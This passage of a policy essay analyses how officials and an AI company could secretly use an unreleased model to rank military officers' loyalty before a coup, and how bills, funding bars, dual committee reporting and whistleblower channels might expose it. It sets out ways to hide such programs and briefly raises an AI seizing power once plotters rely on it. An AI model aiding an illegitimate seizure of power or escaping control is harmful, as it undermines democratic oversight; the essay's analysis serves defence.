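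A full coup seems some way off because it would still need people with weapons, at least until the military has far more autonomous ones. However, a few officials could use a much less capable model to identify likely opponents. Following the advice to share the strongest models would also give spies more places to steal them from.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup by people would make it much easier for an AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to take power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If so, a secret arrangement is dangerous even when the officials have limited aims, since almost nobody would be checking the model.

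Later work has considered whether the AI itself could refuse to take part. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially those working for governments. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that instructs the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, although it does not cover all of the company's specialized models. A refusal could stop officials acting without the company's help, but it would be little use against a secret arrangement that included the company, because the company could supply a version trained to comply.

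### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an AI company lends an unreleased model, free of charge, to an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, like the NSA. Forty people use it on a classified network. The agency calls the work research, and nobody signs a new contract. Three of the users, the agency's head and two other officials, know that the real purpose is to predict which military officers would refuse an unlawful order, as do two company executives. The other 37 users believe they are testing a tool that searches personnel files and messages for signs of espionage.

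A secret arrangement would look mostly ordinary from outside, because agencies have good reasons to examine models before the public sees them. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained about the administration's opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) also raises the possibility that the government could limit a model to approved users under unpublished rules.

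The U.S. Senate intelligence bill, S. 4615, would increase contact between AI companies and intelligence officials. It would have the NSA's AI security center offer a secure place to test companies' models before deployment, with the companies' consent. A three-year pilot program would also let the NSA share secret intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies, including in one-to-one exchanges. Both ideas seem sensible, but the additional legitimate contact would make a secret arrangement easier to hide.

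### Duties that depend on the agency

Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA would not apply, because the model has far fewer than the 500 users in the definition of a major AI system. The agency would not even need to label the model as research to avoid the section. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask the Pentagon how it plans to assess systems outside the definition. Investigators could at least compare the Pentagon's answer with the facts later.

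The same section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025, text from AGORA), has one provision that applies no matter how few people use a tool. It requires the Pentagon's model assessment team to develop a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI. The team's members come from the military services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, and some of them would surely object to a tool that ranked officers by obedience. But the agency's head could choose not to submit the tool, and the statute does not require the team to tell Congress about each use it reviews.

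Section 705 of S. 4615 would probably apply if the agency had not yet started using the model. It covers new uses of AI regardless of the number of users, and it has no exception for research. The agency's lawyers could still argue that people testing a model are not yet considering "employing" it. The Director of National Intelligence would write the report using information from the agencies. The agency's head would leave the model out of the agency's submission, and an honest Director might never know. The committees would receive one report covering every agency and would have no reason to suspect that an entry was missing.

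The reporting duty would still have some value, because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie, or to use a scheme to conceal an important fact, in a document that the law requires an agency to send Congress. An official who could once have hidden the arrangement by saying nothing would have to risk prison to hide it. The threat of prosecution is weaker if the attorney general is also in the arrangement or the president is willing to issue pardons.

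### Surveillance data, signatures and inspectors

Under U.S. Senate bill S. 4402, if the model could read raw FISA data, the attorney general and the Director would both have to vouch for its legality beforehand, regardless of the number of users, the contract or the research label. That would be difficult to do honestly for this tool, so the people behind the arrangement would need to deceive or recruit both officials. Justice Department lawyers already review how agencies handle some of this data, so the attorney general would have a source of information besides the agency's head.

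The plotters could avoid the bill by keeping the model away from FISA data. They might not need that data, because personnel files and messages on government networks could reveal a good deal about an officer's loyalties.

It is unclear whether the agency would need the presidential "AI Determination" that Ashley Deeks proposes. Her 2025 definition concentrates on tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, and this tool only ranks officers until someone acts on the list. If the tool did meet the definition, the requirement would be most useful against officials hiding it from the president, because a lawyer or technician could ask to see the president's signature. A president who was part of the arrangement could sign and tell nobody, or not sign at all.

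A cleared inspector could look for the model without waiting for the agency to declare it. Security staff normally authorize software before it runs on a classified network, so the inspector could ask for their list of approved software and look into anything unfamiliar. The model would also leave traces in the records of who opened which personnel files. To avoid discovery, the officials would have to move the model onto isolated computers, falsify the records or put the work in a special access program that inspectors could not enter. These steps are possible, but they would involve more people.

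### What the company would have to report

The bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would apply to the company if its existing Pentagon deals were worth at least $100 million, although the loan would add nothing to that total. According to Vincent, the company would have to report who has access to its model weights. If it had copied the weights onto the agency's network, an accurate list should include the agency's staff. But the list would go to the Pentagon, where the officials who receive it might be part of the arrangement.

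The company would also have to report thefts and other incidents, but lending a model to the government is neither a theft nor a security breach. Banks has other dangers in mind, and in his interview with Fox he specifically mentioned Chinese nationals who work in American AI laboratories.

The table gives the results for the invented case.

| Duty or proposal | Would it apply? | Who would have to act? | What if that person took part? |
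|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1533 | No, because the model has only 40 users | Secretary of defense | It would make no difference, because no assessment is due |
| S. 4615, section 705 | Probably, if use had not begun | Director of National Intelligence, with the agency heads | The agency's head could leave the model out |
| S. 4402 | Only if the model could read raw FISA data | Attorney general and Director, jointly | The other official might object |
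| Banks–Gillibrand bill | To the company, if its deals are large enough; probably not to the loan | The company, which reports to the Pentagon | The company could omit the loan, or its report could go to officials who already knew |
| Deeks's AI Determination | Unclear | President or a cabinet-level official | The signer could hide the determination or never sign |
| Cleared inspector | Yes, if the law gave access to the whole network | The inspector | The officials would have an ally, though a GAO inspector would be harder for them to choose |

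### Cutting off the money

A funding bar could require officials outside the program to ask whether Congress knows about it. Intelligence agencies already work under a general version of this rule, 50 U.S.C. 3094. They may normally spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress specifically authorized money for it, meaning that the activity and the amount appeared in a budget request. They can move money to an urgent need, but they must notify the committees. But an "activity" can be very broad, so the agency in the invented case could charge its staff's time to a budget line for research on data analysis.

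Congress wrote a more specific rule after some of its members suspected that the government was hiding programs on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. The FY2024 IAA barred the use of its funds for UAP activities inside a special access program, or one with similar restrictions, unless the Director of National Intelligence had given the details to the relevant committees and congressional leaders. It also barred contractors from charging the government for their own UAP research unless they had made the material available to Congress.

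This is a useful model for AI because Congress could cut off a program's money without knowing that the program existed. An AI version could forbid agencies to spend money on using an unreleased model on a classified network until they had reported the model to the committees. The ban should cover salaries, electricity and computers as well as contracts, because a company can lend a model for free. An employee could then cite the law when refusing to work on an unreported model.

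Nobody can tell how well the UFO rule works, because there may have been nothing for it to stop. The Pentagon's UFO office reported in March 2024 that it had found no evidence that the government was hiding extraterrestrial technology.

A funding bar also needs people to enforce it. The officials who certify payments can be personally liable for illegal ones, so they have a strong reason to check an unfamiliar invoice. But in the invented case there is no invoice, and the payroll office would see only the usual salaries. The rule on contractors' research costs would have little effect on an AI company that gets most of its money from investors and private customers.

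### Reporting to several committees at once

The proposals would now send section 1533 briefings to the defense committees and section 705 reports to the intelligence committees. If an agency is both a defense and an intelligence agency, neither group would automatically see what the other had received. Officials could tell the defense committees that a model was an intelligence project and tell the intelligence committees that it was military research.

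Sending the same report to both groups would make that trick much harder. It would also prevent one committee's leaders from suppressing a report, whether because they supported the program or were part of the arrangement. S. 4402 is the best example among the bills because it adds the judiciary committees and two judges.

Reporting to more committees would not reveal a model that the agency's head left out, because every committee would receive the same incomplete list. To limit leaks about the most sensitive programs, Congress could send a short notice to a few cleared staff on each committee and keep the technical details with one committee.

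### A separate report from the company

Congress could get a more independent check by requiring AI companies to report directly to it. If the companies told the committees that they had given agencies access to 12 unreleased models, but the agencies listed only 11, the committees would know that a model was missing from the agencies' list and which company to ask about it.

Some senators have already tried a voluntary form of reporting. In March 2026, after the dispute over Anthropic, six Democrats wrote to six AI companies, which had no legal duty to reply. The senators asked what rules governed the Pentagon's use of the companies' technology and what internal controls existed in case the Pentagon misused it (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies’ Engagements With DOD*, 2026).

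The other U.S. Senate bill from Gillibrand, S. 4656, comes closer to a proper reporting duty, because Congress would hear about the incidents that companies report. It covers formal contracts and any "other agreement" to provide AI, so a free loan might count. It would also apply to existing agreements, as PolicyRisk explains.

But the bill would probably still miss the invented case. The secretary of defense could leave the model off the list of covered models, and the company might avoid having to report a dangerous ability by first telling one official in the arrangement about it. The bill also requires senior approval only for operational use, which excludes experiments "in a controlled environment". The research label would help avoid that approval if the network counted as a controlled environment.

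A better reporting duty would apply whenever a company gives any part of the government access to a model that the public cannot use. The company would notify the intelligence and defense committees within a week, whatever the price or purpose of the access. Two of its officers could sign the notice, one of them from outside the team that sells to the government. The company could list routine tests in a single monthly notice to avoid overwhelming the committees.

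The law would also have to let companies speak to Congress. Under the intelligence-sharing program in S. 4615, a company could share the intelligence it received only with the intelligence agencies and other participating companies, unless the NSA's director expressly allowed otherwise. The provision has no exception for congressional committees. An agency could put a similar term in a nondisclosure agreement about a model, so Congress should state that no such agreement prevents reports to cleared congressional staff.

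Company reports would still fail if the executives who control them were part of the arrangement. In the invented case, two executives could keep the loan off the list, although the engineers who prepared and delivered the model would know about it. Company reports also reveal little about what happens after delivery, as Anthropic's experience showed. An honest company might correctly report a loan for research on espionage without knowing what the officials were doing with the model.

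### Protecting people who speak up

The 37 users who do not know the tool's real purpose may have the best chance of discovering it. One of them might wonder why a tool for catching spies repeatedly asks about officers' attitudes toward the president.

Employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors already have a legal route to Congress. They can bring an inspector general an "urgent concern," such as a serious violation of law or an official's willful withholding of important facts from Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass on the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the Director and get instructions for doing so securely.

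A director could exploit that last step by never sending the instructions. Section 306 of S. 4615 would let the employee go ahead if the instructions do not arrive within seven days, and it would make the same change for the CIA. This small amendment may be more useful against a secret arrangement than some of the bill's long reports, because a senior official could no longer stop a complaint by doing nothing.

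A 2019 case shows the strength and weakness of this route. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible. The acting Director, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it within seven days, after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it fell outside the law. But Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, and the committee received it about three weeks late. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

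Federal law forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who use these channels, but it leaves enforcement to the president, so it offers poor protection to someone whose complaint is about the president or a close ally.

An engineer at the AI company could be in a worse position. The intelligence route covers employees of contractors, but without a new contract, the engineer might not qualify if the company had no other work for the intelligence agencies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would help fill this gap. It would bar employers from retaliating against current or former employees and independent contractors who lawfully report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to regulators, the attorney general or law enforcement, according to Congress Docket.

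The word "lawfully" probably limits the bill's value for classified work. An engineer who gave secret details to a regulator who lacked the right clearance could be committing a crime, and the bill would be unlikely to protect that disclosure. The engineer could perhaps report, without secret details, that the company had lent out an unreleased model, but the loan itself might be classified. The bill also seems to cover only private employers, so the agency's own staff would have to rely on the intelligence route.

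Congress's work on UFOs offers a better model here too. The FY2023 NDAA ordered the Pentagon to set up a secure channel for government staff and contractors to report hidden UFO programs, and provided that nondisclosure agreements do not stop them from using it. If a report concerns a restricted program that officials have not clearly disclosed to Congress, the secretary of defense must tell the committees and congressional leaders within 72 hours of determining this. A similar channel for AI would help an engineer who did not know which officials to trust. Its reports should go to GAO or the committees instead of the Pentagon, because a secretary who was part of the arrangement could keep a report from Congress by never making that determination.

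Any such channel needs someone to notice the problem. Suppose each of the 37 unwitting users had a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95<sup>37</sup>, or about 85%. If AI agents did most of the work and only four unwitting people remained, the chance would fall to about 19%.

The real chances are unknown, and people who work together often share the same suspicions or fear of speaking. But the drop illustrates the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. As agencies hand more work to AI agents, whistleblower protections will probably expose less wrongdoing, and Congress will need to rely more on inspectors who can read the agents' logs. Those logs should go automatically to a system that the program's managers cannot alter.
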